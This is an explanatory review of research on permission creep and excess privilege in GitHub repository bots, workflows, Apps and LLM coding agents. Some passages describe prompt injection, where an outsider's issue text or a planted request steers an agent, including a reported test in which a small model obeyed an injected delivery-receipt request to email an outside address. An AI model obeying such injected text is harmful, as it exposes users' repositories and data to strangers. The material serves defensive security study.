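# What research on repository bots shows about permission creep in AI agents

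## Repository bots, LLM agents and how they get permissions

Software projects keep their code in a repository, a store that records each change and its author. GitHub is the largest host of repositories. People propose changes to a project's code there by opening a pull request, which somebody else normally reviews before merging. Bug reports and requests go into issues, discussion threads attached to the repository. The project's maintainers review changes and decide which people and programs may write to the repository.

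A repository bot is a program that does part of this work automatically, such as commenting, labelling, or opening and merging pull requests. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) now do many of the same jobs with wider discretion. Both need permission to act, and either can leave a project with permission creep, the gradual build-up of permissions that no longer serve a purpose. Researchers have studied repository bots since at least 2016. Agents are much newer to this work, so most of the long-run evidence is about bots.

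### What counts as a bot

In their introduction to a journal issue on software engineering bots, Shihab, Wagner and colleagues (2022) describe them as applications that react to events or messages by running automated tasks. Dependabot, probably the best known, monitors a project's dependencies (the outside libraries its code relies on) and opens a pull request when a newer version of one appears. Other bots triage, or sort, incoming issues. A "stale" bot, for instance, marks or closes issues that nobody has touched for a long time. The sample job for one in GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs* has write access only to issues and pull requests.

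Some bots also merge pull requests. The team behind Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, built a bot to sync pull requests on GitHub with a copy of the project on GitLab, another code host. After users asked for more features, the bot also began to merge pull requests, track the ones with conflicts and copy fixes back to older versions.

Developers disagree about which of these tools count as bots. Erlenhov, de Oliveira Neto and Leitner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development*, interviewed 21 practitioners, surveyed 111 more and concluded that no single definition would fit. Of the 60 respondents who had used bots, 48% leaned towards seeing a bot as something they can chat with, 19% towards autonomy, meaning that the tool starts work without a person's command, and 13% towards "smartness" beyond that of an ordinary tool. The rest fitted none of the three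 views.

The number of bots counted depends heavily on the definition used. Erlenhov et al. (2022), in *Dependency management bots in open-source systems*, started with an existing dataset of more than 13 million commits (saved changes to code) that its makers had attributed to bots. They selected the most widely adopted tools and merged duplicate identities, which left 54 tools. One author then classified each tool using a flow chart based on the earlier interviews, checking whether it does software engineering work, whether it chats, whether a person has to start it and whether it produces anything non-trivial. Only 10 of the 54 qualified as development bots, and nine of those managed dependencies. Bors, though known as a bot, did not qualify because it acts only when a developer tells it to.

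Shihab and colleagues report that over 60% of the 1,000 most popular repositories use bots, but that figure depends on what the underlying study counted as a bot. Findings about how developers work with "bots" are also largely about dependency updaters. For questions of permission, the broad definition of a bot is the useful one, because a simple script with write access to the code can do as much damage as a sophisticated one, and GitHub's access controls don't distinguish between them.

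### Personal tokens and GitHub Apps

GitHub divides access into permission scopes. Each covers one kind of resource, such as repository contents or issues, and a program generally has no access, read access or write access to it. The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. How easily a project can follow this principle depends on how the bot gets access, and there are three main ways.

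The simplest way to grant a bot permissions is to give it a user account like a person's. The bot then identifies itself with a personal access token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. Whoever creates the token chooses its permissions, which can't exceed the account's own. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a "classic" token reaches every repository that the account can reach, while the newer "fine-grained" type covers a single owner's resources and can be limited to far fewer permissions. GitHub recommends the newer type, but for now only a classic token can write to a public repository whose owner has not made the user a member. Many bots that offer changes to other people's projects are in this position.

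A personal token can last indefinitely if its creator sets no expiry date and the organization sets no maximum lifetime. GitHub deletes tokens that go unused for a year, which removes those of abandoned bots but not those of bots that run every day with more permissions than they use. It is mostly up to the creator to replace such a token with one that has fewer permissions. An organization can also require its approval before fine-grained tokens can access its private resources. Classic tokens, which are broader, skip this approval unless the organization has restricted them, as GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* explains.

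A token can have more permissions than it needs from the start. GitHub publishes ready-made links for the most common kinds of token, and the one for updating code and opening pull requests also includes permission to edit workflow files, the scripts that run a project's automation. In a note in the template, GitHub tells users to remove that permission if they don't need it.

A GitHub App, by contrast, is an outside service that an account owner installs on chosen repositories, and it acts under its own name. The App's developer picks its permissions. Every App starts with none, and GitHub tells developers to select the minimum, but the person installing the App sees a finished list and grants it as it stands.

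GitHub's instructions for installed Apps describe no way for an installer to remove individual permissions. The installer can review the permissions, change which repositories the App can reach, suspend the App or uninstall it. A maintainer who wants a bot's labels but not its write access to the code therefore has to accept both or neither, unless the developer agrees to change the App.

When a developer requests more permissions for an App, GitHub notifies the owner of each account that has installed it. If the owner refuses, the App keeps its current permissions, though it may stop working as expected. This makes it harder for permissions to grow unnoticed, but the owner can approve more with one click and has no equally easy way to reduce them in their own settings.

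The installation has no end date either, and it stays in place after the person who set it up leaves the organization. GitHub presents this as an advantage, since the automation keeps working. The credentials that the App uses from day to day each last one hour. The developer can request one with fewer permissions or fewer repositories than the installation allows, but never more. The installer has no control that requires the developer to request these narrower credentials.

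When an App acts on its own behalf, whether a request succeeds depends only on the App's permissions. If an outsider's comment triggers an App that can write code, the outsider's lack of write access does not limit the App.

### The workflow token, and one workflow file

The third way for a bot to get access needs no outside service. GitHub Actions runs automation inside a repository, and a workflow is a file that specifies what to run and when. The workflow below checks the style of a project's documentation. It is shortened from an example in *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2026), which was adapted from activeadmin, a framework for building administration pages.

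```yaml
name: Check documentation
on: pull_request
jobs:
  markdownlint:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
      - name: Fetch the code
        uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - name: Find the changed files
        uses: tj-actions/changed-files@v47
      - name: Post style problems
        uses: reviewdog/action-markdownlint@v0
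```

The line beginning with `on` sets the trigger, which is activity on a pull request. The workflow has one job, `markdownlint`, which runs three steps in order on a Linux machine. Each step here calls an action, a reusable component usually written by someone outside the project. The permissions block lets the job read the repository's contents and write to pull requests. When a permissions block lists any scope, every unlisted scope is set to none.

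GitHub turns the block into a credential called the workflow token, or `GITHUB_TOKEN`. GitHub creates a new token for each job, limits it to the one repository and cancels it when the job ends. The token can last at most six hours on GitHub's own machines and 24 hours on a machine that the project runs itself. Whoever edits the workflow file chooses the permissions and can narrow them by changing a line. Of the three routes, this is the only one where the project sets the permissions itself, in a file that anyone can review like the rest of the code.

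It still falls short of least privilege, because GitHub grants permissions to a whole job and all the steps share them. In the example, the first step needs to read the contents, the second needs to read pull requests, and only the third needs to write to them, but the second step also holds the write permission. Moazen and colleagues point out that an attacker who gained control of the second step's action could use this permission to approve pull requests. The workflow's author could put each step in its own job, but jobs do not share files or data automatically, so the workflow would become longer and harder to maintain.

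The token's short life limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but the permission itself lasts as long as the permissions block stays in the workflow file, because GitHub issues an equally powerful token at each run.

Many workflow files, including the real activeadmin file, have no permissions block. The repository's default then applies, which depends partly on the repository's age. GitHub (2021) introduced the block so that authors could follow least privilege. Before that, the token had write access to many parts of the repository, except on pull requests from forks (copies of the repository that belong to someone else). GitHub (2023) judged the read-and-write default too permissive and made read-only the default for new organizations and repositories, but left existing ones unchanged. An older project may therefore still give write access to every workflow whose author didn't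 restrict it.

A workflow file can also raise a run's permissions above the read-only default. In *A Preliminary Study of Privilege Life Cycle*, Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo traced how GitHub sets these permissions. GitHub starts with the repository's setting and then applies the workflow file, which can lower or raise them.

### What write access allows

Moazen and colleagues list 16 scopes that a workflow token can carry and rate the risk of each for a public repository. The table shows the scopes that matter most for bots. The wording for `actions` follows Benedetti and colleagues, who describe that scope more specifically.

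| Scope | What write access allows | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| `contents` | Change the code, including planting a backdoor | Critical |
| `deployments` | Start or alter the release of software to live systems | Critical |
| `pull-requests` | Open, approve, edit or close proposed changes | High |
| `packages` | Publish or replace the packages that users download | High |
| `actions` | Start and cancel workflows, approve or reject runs | High |
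| `checks` | Fake the results of automated tests | Medium |
| `issues` | Post and edit in issue threads, with the risk of spam and deception | Low |

These ratings cover each scope separately, but bots usually hold several. An ordinary dependency bot needs `contents` to put its update on a branch and `pull-requests` to propose it, so even a well-configured one ranks near the top of the table. A triage bot can manage with just `issues`. The low rating for that scope makes sense as long as only people read the threads. It is harder to justify when another program reads an issue and acts on it, as LLM agents do, because an outsider can then write text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection).

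### Coding agents and agentic workflows

A coding agent, such as Copilot, Claude or Codex, is a language model that reads files, runs commands and changes code to carry out a task. A developer can run one by hand and watch it. In an agentic workflow, the agent runs inside GitHub Actions, on a schedule or when something happens in the repository, without anyone having to start or guide it. Such an agent does a repository bot's job and gets its access in much the same way.

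GitHub has its own format for this, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on October 28, 2026, as Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reported. The author writes one text file in two parts. Settings go at the top, between two lines of dashes, and the task follows in plain language. Here is a small file modelled on the example in GitHub's *About Workflows*:

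```markdown
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions: read-all
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
---
# Unclear issues
Read the new issue. If a maintainer could not act on it
as written, ask its author for the missing details.
```

A compiler turns this into an ordinary workflow file. The trigger and permissions work as before, but a request replaces the list of steps, and the model decides what counts as unclear and what to ask. GitHub still recommends conventional workflows for builds, tests and deployments, and agentic ones for work that requires interpretation.

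The `safe-outputs` setting is the main safeguard. The agent itself has only read access. To comment, it produces a structured request, and a separate job with its own write permission checks the request and carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes this process in detail. It separates the agent from the write credential, whereas the steps of an ordinary job share a token. The protections do not cover write permissions that a workflow author grants directly, or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

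Some workflow authors do grant write access directly. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a triage workflow from the kubestellar/console project that runs when someone assigns an issue. If the assignee is Copilot and the issue carries a certain label, the agent is to add two more labels and post no comments. The settings cap the number of labels at three but also grant `issues: write`, which covers commenting. As far as permissions go, only the written instructions rule out comments.

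The file's settings and task text can also stop matching. The compiled workflow has the settings built in but loads the task text afresh at each run, so someone can expand or narrow the agent's job without changing its permissions. Authors revise these texts often, sometimes with help from agents. In the repository for Microsoft's .NET runtime, one agentic workflow looks for test failures every 12 hours and files issues about them, and a second attempts repairs. A third checks the work of both each day and proposes changes to their instructions, which people then review.

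### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what researchers know about such programs comes from repository mining, which means collecting public files and histories in bulk and counting what is in them. Khelifi and colleagues searched GitHub for a sentence that the compiler includes in the workflow files it generates. Because a search returns at most 1,000 results, they split it by file size to stay under the limit, and found 4,533 files in 1,528 repositories. They dropped repositories with fewer than ten stars to exclude toy projects, traced the rest back to their sources and finished with 1,248 files from 276 repositories. Mining lets researchers follow a file through its whole history at a scale no other method reaches. They cannot use it to study private projects, or anything stored in settings rather than files, such as a repository's default permissions or the scopes of a personal token.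 A permissions block shows what an author granted, but finding out whether the job used it requires running the job or analysing its code. Commit data also leave out bots that only comment or label, and a person and a bot sometimes share an account.

Interviews and surveys can reveal people's reasons, which files rarely record. Erlenhov and colleagues recruited 21 interviewees through their industry contacts and spoke with each for 15 to 45 minutes. So many interviewees brought up trust in bots unprompted that the researchers added a question about it. Interviews with 21 people, most of them at large companies, can't show how common a view is. The survey gives percentages, but only for people who chose to answer, and only about half of them had used a bot. Both methods are also weak at finding the permissions that creep would leave behind, because a maintainer who has forgotten that a bot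 can still push code will not mention it.

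## How far permissions exceed what the work needs

Excess permission is permission that a program holds but does not need for its work, regardless of when it was granted. Papers usually call such a program over-privileged. A program has excess permission in a scope if it holds a higher level of access there than it needs.

To measure excess permissions, a researcher has to find out what access the program holds, which a public file may not show, and work out what it needs, because no file states that. The researcher also has to decide whether to judge a step, a job or a whole workflow, and whether to count access that anyone on the internet already has. Published figures for excess permissions in GitHub workflows range from 46.3% to 99.8%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers settle these questions.

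In activeadmin's Markdown-linting job, all three steps hold `contents: read` and `pull-requests: write`. The table compares these permissions with those that Moazen and colleagues say the steps need.

| Step | Needs | Holds without needing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the code | `contents: read` | `pull-requests: write` |
| Find the changed files | `pull-requests: read` | `contents: read`, and write instead of read on `pull-requests` |
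| Post style problems | `pull-requests: write` | `contents: read` |

The job as a whole has no excess permissions, because the block grants exactly what its three steps need between them. But each step has more access than it needs on its own. All three can write to pull requests, though only the last needs to. The last step's only excess is permission to read the code, so if reading public code doesn't count as excess, only the first two steps have any.

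### Workflows with no permissions block

The highest and oldest figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022). Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged, with read and write access where read access should be enough. To get this figure, they checked each workflow for a permissions block. Only 900 (0.2%) had one, and they assumed the rest had GitHub's default, which was write access at the time. Of the 900, 62% limited the token to reading.

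The 99.8% figure is therefore the share of workflows that kept the default permissions. Few developers could have had long to change them, because GitHub introduced the permissions block only in 2021, and the researchers found the repositories through a public archive of GitHub events from 2019 to July 2021.

The figure also does not measure need. Koishybayev and colleagues argued from principle that a system for testing and releasing software has to read the code and write to deployments, but should seldom have to change the code. This standard is reasonable, but they did not check it against what each workflow did. Their sample also favoured workflows that write something, because they selected projects in which the account behind workflow activity had left a trace. Such workflows need write access to whatever they change, such as issues if they label them or the code if they push generated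 files.

Later papers tend to drop these qualifications. For example, *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026) cites the 99.8% figure as the share of workflows that run with excessive privileges.

A more recent study, *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025), found no permissions block in 71.2% of the workflow files it sampled. The random sample of 382 files was drawn from 27,863 files in 7,668 Java, Python and C++ projects, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. The block was missing from 83.3% of the C++ files and 63.2% of the Java files.

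A missing permissions block is weaker evidence of excess permissions now than it was in 2021. Abrokwah and Ghaleb describe GitHub's default as write access to everything, but their sample admits any project created before the end of 2024, so it can include projects that began with the read-only default of 2023. Some of the files without a block may therefore run with a read-only token. The check can also miss excess permissions, because a file passes even if its block grants every permission.

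The sample cannot show which default applies, because the default is a repository setting. Kubo and colleagues had the same limitation in their survey of security practices in 338,812 public repositories, and left out practices that projects configure on a settings page.

The sample also doesn't show why authors omit the permissions block. In 51.3% of the files, the block, a time limit for jobs and a fixed version of the operating system were all missing. Abrokwah and Ghaleb take such overlaps as a sign of a common cause, probably GitHub's permissive defaults. The defaults may well be the reason, but the overlap isn't evidence for it, because each omission is so frequent that all three would coincide in about 54% of files by chance alone.

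The fall from 99.8% to 71.2% is not a measured trend either, because the two studies sampled different kinds of repositories. Abrokwah and Ghaleb included only repositories with at least ten stars and 50 workflow runs, and covered three programming languages. Koishybayev and colleagues included repositories of any size, and about 60% of them had no stars.

### Comparing permissions held with permissions needed

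Although the setting is hidden, the build log of a run lists the permissions that the token received. The security company Palo Alto Networks used these logs in a 2023 study of the 2,000 most-starred public projects with GitHub Actions, which had about 6,000 workflows. The study covered only runs triggered by code pushes, because runs triggered by pull requests from forks get a read-only token by default.

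To estimate which permissions an action needs, the company wrote a program that reads the action's source code, finds each request to GitHub and maps it to a permission. About half of the 1,000 most popular actions made no requests to the repository, so they needed no permissions from the token. Two or three of the 13 scopes were enough for 94% of the actions.

Palo Alto Networks found that 93% of the projects had at least one workflow with more permissions than its actions needed. Excess permissions appeared in 86% of the projects that set no permissions in their workflow files and 36% of those that set limits. Some of the projects that set limits granted the wrong scopes, and others used one permissions block for a whole workflow whose jobs had different needs. Workflow authors have little guidance on which permissions to grant, because GitHub keeps no central list of what each action requires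 and the people who maintain actions rarely document it.

The 36% is the most informative of these numbers because it covers projects that did not simply accept a default. The totals deserve some caution. The company reports that 80% of projects set no permissions, but weighting the two groups accordingly gives about 76% with excess permissions, not 93%, and the company does not explain the difference. It also estimated need from third-party actions only, so it may have counted as excess some permissions that a workflow's own shell commands required.

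GitHub (2023) made a similar observation, without giving a number, when it released a tool that monitors workflows and recommends minimum permissions. It wrote that default settings still gave a significant number of workflows a token with full write access that they did not need.

The automated checker GHAST also tests whether the permissions a workflow declares match the ones it requires. Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo (2022) built it for *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* and ran it on the supply chains of 50 projects. It found 24,905 security issues, but that total includes outdated components, exposed secrets and openings for injected commands, so it is not a count of excess permissions.

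Scanners can also disagree about the same file. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, ran nine scanners on 2,722 workflows and checked a sample of 54 by hand. Scanners that looked for the same class of weakness differed substantially in how many real cases they caught and in how many of their warnings were correct. The comparison covers ten classes of weakness together, but a scanner's estimate of how common excessive permissions are also depends on its rules.

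### Steps that share one token

Moazen and colleagues measured the excess permissions that remain when the permissions block is as tight as GitHub allows. They took 500 workflows from the most-starred repositories in October 2026 and extracted 12,915 jobs. For each action in a job, they looked up the permissions it needs in a knowledge base that the security company StepSecurity maintains. The job should have the union of these permissions. They counted a job as over-privileged if at least one of its steps needed fewer permissions than this union.

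By that definition, 5,986 jobs, or 46.3%, were over-privileged. The calculation assumes that the workflow's author granted each job only the union of the permissions its steps need, regardless of what the workflow file actually grants. A job with a single step therefore can't count as over-privileged, even if its token can write to everything in the repository. The 46.3% reflects a limit in GitHub's design, whereas the 99.8% reflects authors who left a default in place.

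The percentage also depends heavily on the knowledge base. Only 6,175 jobs had at least two steps whose needs it listed, and 97% of those were over-privileged. Another 3,816 had one such step, sometimes because the knowledge base lacked entries for their other steps, and the remaining 2,924 had none. Moazen and colleagues considered instead using a dataset produced by a code-analysis tool called COSSETER. The result could then not have exceeded 14.5%, the share of jobs that would have had two or more steps with known needs. Better coverage would probably raise the share of over-privileged jobs above 46.3%, since nearly every job they could assess was over-privileged.

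The sample averages about 26 jobs per workflow, which is odd because the median in Abrokwah and Ghaleb's data is one. Either some very large workflows dominate the total, or the 500 refers to something other than single files.

### What the steps used when they ran

A list of needs is only an estimate, so Moazen and colleagues also ran some of the jobs and recorded what each step did. Their system, Granite, keeps the real workflow token away from the steps. Each step gets a temporary identifier instead, and sends its requests through a controller that holds the token. The controller works out which permission a request requires, notes it against the step and passes the request on. (Granite can also block requests, but for this test it only recorded them.)

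The test of Granite used 48 jobs, chosen to cover as many different actions as possible. It excluded jobs that needed external secrets or non-Linux machines. Eight jobs failed with or without Granite, and one failed only with it. Of the 39 that ran, 38 had at least one step that did not use all of the job's permissions.

That 97% shows that the knowledge base's flags were nearly always right. It doesn't measure how common excess permission is, because all 48 jobs came from those the knowledge base had already flagged. A separate comparison also supports the flags' accuracy. The 39 jobs contained 178 pairings of a job with an action. The knowledge base had entries for 123 of them, and in 105 of those its list exactly matched what Granite observed.

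Much of the excess was harmless. On a public repository, anyone can read the code, the workflow runs and the attestations (signed records of how software was built). When Moazen and colleagues ignored read access to those three scopes, the number of over-privileged jobs fell from 38 to 14, or 36% of the 39 jobs examined. Applying that fraction to the 46.3% suggests that about one job in six has excess that matters. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess, because the researchers picked the 39 jobs for variety and not at random.

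GitHub's own monitoring tool takes the narrower view and doesn't report permissions for reading public data. This was the main reason its results differed from Granite's in 23 jobs. When those permissions were excluded, the results matched in 27 of the 30 jobs compared. The narrower view would be wrong for a private repository, where a step with unneeded read access could leak the code.

Observed use can understate need. One popular action opens a pull request only if the job has changed some files, so its write permission looks unnecessary in a run without changes. Moazen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by triggering every event and condition they could identify in each workflow. Estimates from source code have errors in both directions. COSSETER lists write access to workflows for an action that uploads files, although the action uses a separate credential and never needs that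 access. It also misses the write access that two other actions need, because they run Git as a separate program to push their changes.

### How serious the excess is

To measure severity, Moazen and colleagues drew a second sample, the 20 most popular repositories with flagged jobs, and confirmed excess permissions in 42 jobs. Those jobs had 83 excess scopes. On the researchers' risk scale, 20 of the scopes were critical (24.1%), 29 high (34.9%), one medium and 33 low (39.8%). The ratings reflect the damage somebody could do with the permissions, not harm that occurred.

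The scope for repository contents appeared most often, in 37 of the 83 cases, followed by pull requests with 25. Contents is the only one of these scopes that can be rated critical, and only with write access. So in 20 of the 37 cases, steps had unneeded permission to change the project's code, and in the other 17 they had unneeded permission to read it.

The 42 jobs had about six steps on average, and few of those steps needed write access. Exactly one step needed it in 34 jobs, two steps did in three jobs, and none did in the other five.

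The sample is small and uneven. Ten of the 42 jobs came from Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, and another five from the web library axios. The severity split therefore describes a few large, busy projects. It also assumes that the repositories are public, so Moazen and colleagues call it a lower bound.

### One job under each definition

The linting job gets a different verdict from each of these measures. The last column of the table shows the verdict on the same job without its permissions block, as in activeadmin's real file.

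| Measure | Reported share | Linting job with its block | Without the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues: token left at the default | 99.8% of workflows | Not counted | Counted |
| Abrokwah and Ghaleb: no permissions block | 71.2% of workflows | Not counted | Counted |
| Palo Alto Networks: token exceeds what the actions need | 93% of projects | Probably not counted | Depends on the repository's default |
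| Moazen and colleagues: some step needs less than the job | 46.3% of jobs | Counted | Counted |

A project can leave the first two groups by adding a permissions block, even a careless one, to each workflow. To pass Palo Alto Networks' test, it has to find out which permissions its actions need. No permissions block would get the linting job out of the last group, because the excess permissions come from its steps sharing a token. The job's author would have to split it up or use a system that limits each step's permissions separately.

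### The gap on GitHub Apps

No published study seems to have compared the permissions that GitHub Apps request with those they use, so the evidence on excess permissions covers workflows far better than Apps. This is probably because workflows are easier to study. Anyone can read a workflow file in a public repository, and Moazen and colleagues could copy whole repositories and run their jobs. An App usually runs on its developer's servers, where outsiders can't read its code or watch its requests.

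A useful study could check just a few dozen popular Apps, which would cover most installations. *GitHub Marketplace for Automation and Innovation in Software Production* (2024) covers 440 Apps and has install counts for 374 of them. The average is about 7,530 installs, but 92% of the Apps fall below it. Three Apps (GitHub's Learning Lab, the testing service Travis CI and Slack's integration) had about two million installs combined, roughly 70% of the total.

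The closest evidence so far comes from other platforms. Li, Tian and Jin (*OAuthHub*, 2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for its office software and judged that 50 of them (81%) requested more access than their functions needed. They could not see the source code, so two of the researchers independently inferred each app's needs from its description and then resolved their disagreements. They also picked the apps to cover a range of categories, so the 81% is only a rough indication for that marketplace and can't be used to estimate a figure for GitHub.

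The cause they identify may carry over better than the number. Google's permissions are broad, so developers who want narrower access often can't request it. For instance, a travel service that only needs flight confirmations has to request access to all of a user's email. Koishybayev and colleagues described the same problem on GitHub in 2022. Outside testing services such as Travis CI asked for read-only access to code on two rival hosts, but on GitHub the only permission they could request gave full access to all of a user's repositories, public and private. GitHub Apps have separate scopes that let developers request less access, but it is unknown how many do.

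The data for Microsoft's office software cover only the permissions that apps request. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) analyses 1,069 apps and finds more than 300 distinct permissions, with several apps on the public marketplace requesting over 20 each. Apps in use at one organization tended to request fewer, perhaps because administrators rejected apps that requested more or because the organization used different kinds of app. A long list of requests does not prove that an app requests more than it needs, because some apps have many functions.

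Li and colleagues also looked at when apps need their access. Of the 62 apps, 36 needed it when the user did something, 19 needed it at regular intervals, and seven needed it only once, during installation. Most services that grant this kind of access withdraw it only after an app has not used it for six months, and a few never withdraw it. An app that needed data only during installation can therefore keep its access long afterward.

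## What permission creep is and whether repositories show it

Permission creep, which security papers often call privilege creep, is the build-up over time of permissions that were once justified, or that somebody added for a purpose, but that the work no longer needs. A simple case is an app that needed access only during installation and still has it a year later.

To identify permission creep, a researcher has to follow both a program's permissions and its work over time. Figures for excess permission come from snapshots, which can show that a program holds a permission it does not need, but not whether it needed that permission last year. Nobody seems to have published a study that tracks both permissions and work over time for a large set of repositories, so it is unknown how common creep is there. Individual cases show that it happens. A large study of workflow files also shows that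 most edits to permissions are additions, but an added line can reduce a program's access as well as increase it.

### How creep differs from other excess permission

Suppose a bot that labels new issues has write access to the code as well as the `issues: write` permission it needs. The code access is permission creep if the bot used to save label statistics to a file in the repository and the maintainer removed that feature but kept the permission. If the maintainer copied the permission from a template and the bot never needed it, the grant was too broad from the start. If the maintainer wants the bot to update a documentation page next spring, the grant came too early.

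The bot has the same permissions today in all three cases, and somebody could do the same damage with them. The cases differ in their history, and therefore in their remedy. A careful reviewer at installation would have removed the permission that came from the template, but would rightly have approved the one for the statistics file, because the bot needed it then.

A separate problem arises when the maintainer replaces the labelling script with an LLM agent. The agent still needs `issues: write`, so there is no permission creep. But the same permission is now more dangerous, because the script could only choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas the agent can write whatever its model produces, perhaps prompted by a stranger's issue. The danger can also increase without any edit to the repository if the company behind the agent moves it to a more capable model.

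| Situation | Needed before | Needed now | Needed later | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad from the start | No | No | No | A smaller grant |
| Granted too early | No | No | Yes | A grant when the work begins |
| Permission creep | Yes | No | No | Expiry or removal |
| Same permission, more capable program | Yes | Yes | Yes | A new decision on what this program may hold |

Creep can happen without anyone adding a permission, as it did when the labelling bot's work shrank and its permissions stayed the same. Permissions can also grow without creep. In October 2025 Cortex, a developer-tools company, asked customers to approve two more permissions for its GitHub App, to read administration data and GitHub Copilot Business data, for a new feature that reports on how teams use Copilot. If a customer approves the request and uses the reports, the app needs the added access. If that customer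 later stops using the reports but leaves the access in place, it becomes creep. If a customer approves the request without wanting the feature, the added access is excessive from that day, so the problem is a grant that was too broad, not creep.

### Hard cases

A disused App is easy to misjudge because its permissions have not changed. Wu's *The GitHub Apps You Installed Months Ago Still Have Full Access* describes a deployment service installed about six months earlier for a one-time setup. It could still change administration settings, webhooks (automatic notifications to other services) and pull requests in every repository it could access. The permissions the setup used became creep once it was finished, while any it did not use were excessive from the start. Wu does not say which permissions the setup used.

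Wu also found that an AI coding assistant could act under Wu's name across four GitHub accounts, two of them organizations that Wu did not solely control. Wu had authorized this months earlier for one narrow task. If the task concerned a single account, access to the other three was excessive from the start, and only access to that one account became creep. Nobody had misused either grant. This anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that one grant can involve both problems.

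According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub automatically revokes personal tokens that go unused for a year. The same limit applies to OAuth tokens, which let an outside service act for a user. Installed GitHub Apps have no such limit, so an unused App keeps its access until the account's owner suspends or uninstalls it.

Disuse is also an imperfect sign that a project no longer needs a permission. A release workflow may have permission to undo bad releases and go two years without a bad release. The project still needs that permission, so it is not creep. A permission for an annual task may likewise go unused for eleven months of the year. A bot may also regularly use a permission that the project no longer needs, for example to post a weekly report that nobody has read since the team moved its planning elsewhere. Any rule that removes permissions after a fixed period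 of disuse will therefore remove some needed permissions and leave some unneeded ones in place.

In an agentic workflow, permission creep can begin when someone edits the written instructions. If the author deletes the instruction to post comments but leaves the permission to post them, the workflow keeps a permission it no longer needs, though its settings look the same as before. The triage workflow from kubestellar/console has `issues: write` even though a separate job applies its labels. This may be creep from an earlier version that needed the permission, or the author may have granted too much at the start, and the current file doesn't show which.

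### Measuring creep within one task

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to count these kinds of excess separately. It treats a task as a series of steps and compares the permissions a program can use at each step with those the step needs.

Their broadest measure, capability-step exposure, counts the permissions the program has but doesn't need at each step, then adds up those counts. If Aₜ is the set of permissions the program can use at step t, and Pₜ is the set the step needs, the total is the sum of |Aₜ − Pₜ| over all steps. A permission that is available but unneeded for four steps adds four to the total.

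Stale-after-use exposure counts only the permissions that an earlier step needed but no current or later step needs. It is the sum over all steps t of |(Aₜ − Fₜ) ∩ Hₜ|, where Hₜ is the set of permissions needed before step t and Fₜ is the set needed at step t or later. Yu and colleagues treat this as the direct measure of creep. A third measure, residual privilege debt, is the number of permissions still usable after the task ends. It includes permissions the task never needed, so it doesn't measure creep alone.

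Their three-step example also applies to a repository. An agent reads an issue (which needs `issues: read`), pushes a branch with a fix (`contents: write`) and comments on a related pull request (`pull-requests: write`). The table shows how many unneeded permissions the agent has at each step under three ways of granting them.

| Way of granting | Read issue | Push branch | Post comment | Total exposure | Stale exposure | Left at the end |
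|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start, never revoked | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Each on demand, never revoked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent has all three permissions from the start, it always has two that the current step does not need, which adds up to six units of exposure over the three steps. Three of those units come from stale permissions, with one at the second step, because the agent has finished reading the issue, and two at the third. The other three come from permissions the agent received too early.

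Granting each permission on demand removes the early exposure and halves the total, but leaves the stale exposure at three, which only expiry reduces. An ordinary GitHub Actions job with these three scopes in its permissions block works like the first row while it runs, because all its steps share one token from the start.

Yu and colleagues then applied the measures to 12 tasks they had written themselves, four each for storage, communication and cloud operations. Each task had four to seven steps, and each step needed one permission that no other step needed. They added a fourth way of granting permissions, which let the program use every permission in the task's field, including many the task never needed. The averages below are per task. The figures for early grants are the total minus the other two columns.

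| Way of granting | Too early | Stale | Never needed | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the field | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 117.33 |
| All that the task needs, at the start | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Each on demand, never revoked | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Each for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the right permissions at the start cuts total exposure by 78% but leaves creep unchanged. A project that published only the total could therefore report a large fall in excess permission without reducing creep.

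The numbers follow from how the researchers built the tasks. In a task of n steps that each need a different permission, granting all the permissions at the start always gives n(n − 1) units of exposure, half of them stale. If the tasks are spread evenly between four and seven steps, the averages are exactly 26 units of exposure and 13 stale units. The exercise confirms that the measures make the distinctions they should, but it doesn't show how much creep real agents accumulate.

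A second test used a language model, Qwen2 7B, which is small and old by the standards of current coding agents. The model had to read an email, draft a reply, send it and archive the original in a simulated mailbox. In half of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the reply contained a request to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to send that message in all 12 of those runs. It succeeded in the nine where it still had permission to send and failed in the three where that permission had expired. The model completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

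This clearly shows why stale permissions matter, but only for one model, one task and one injected request. The three repetitions of each condition produced the same sequence of actions, so they add little. The receipt also arrived after the legitimate email, which is when expiry helps. If the request had arrived while the model still needed to send email, expiry alone would not have removed the permission.

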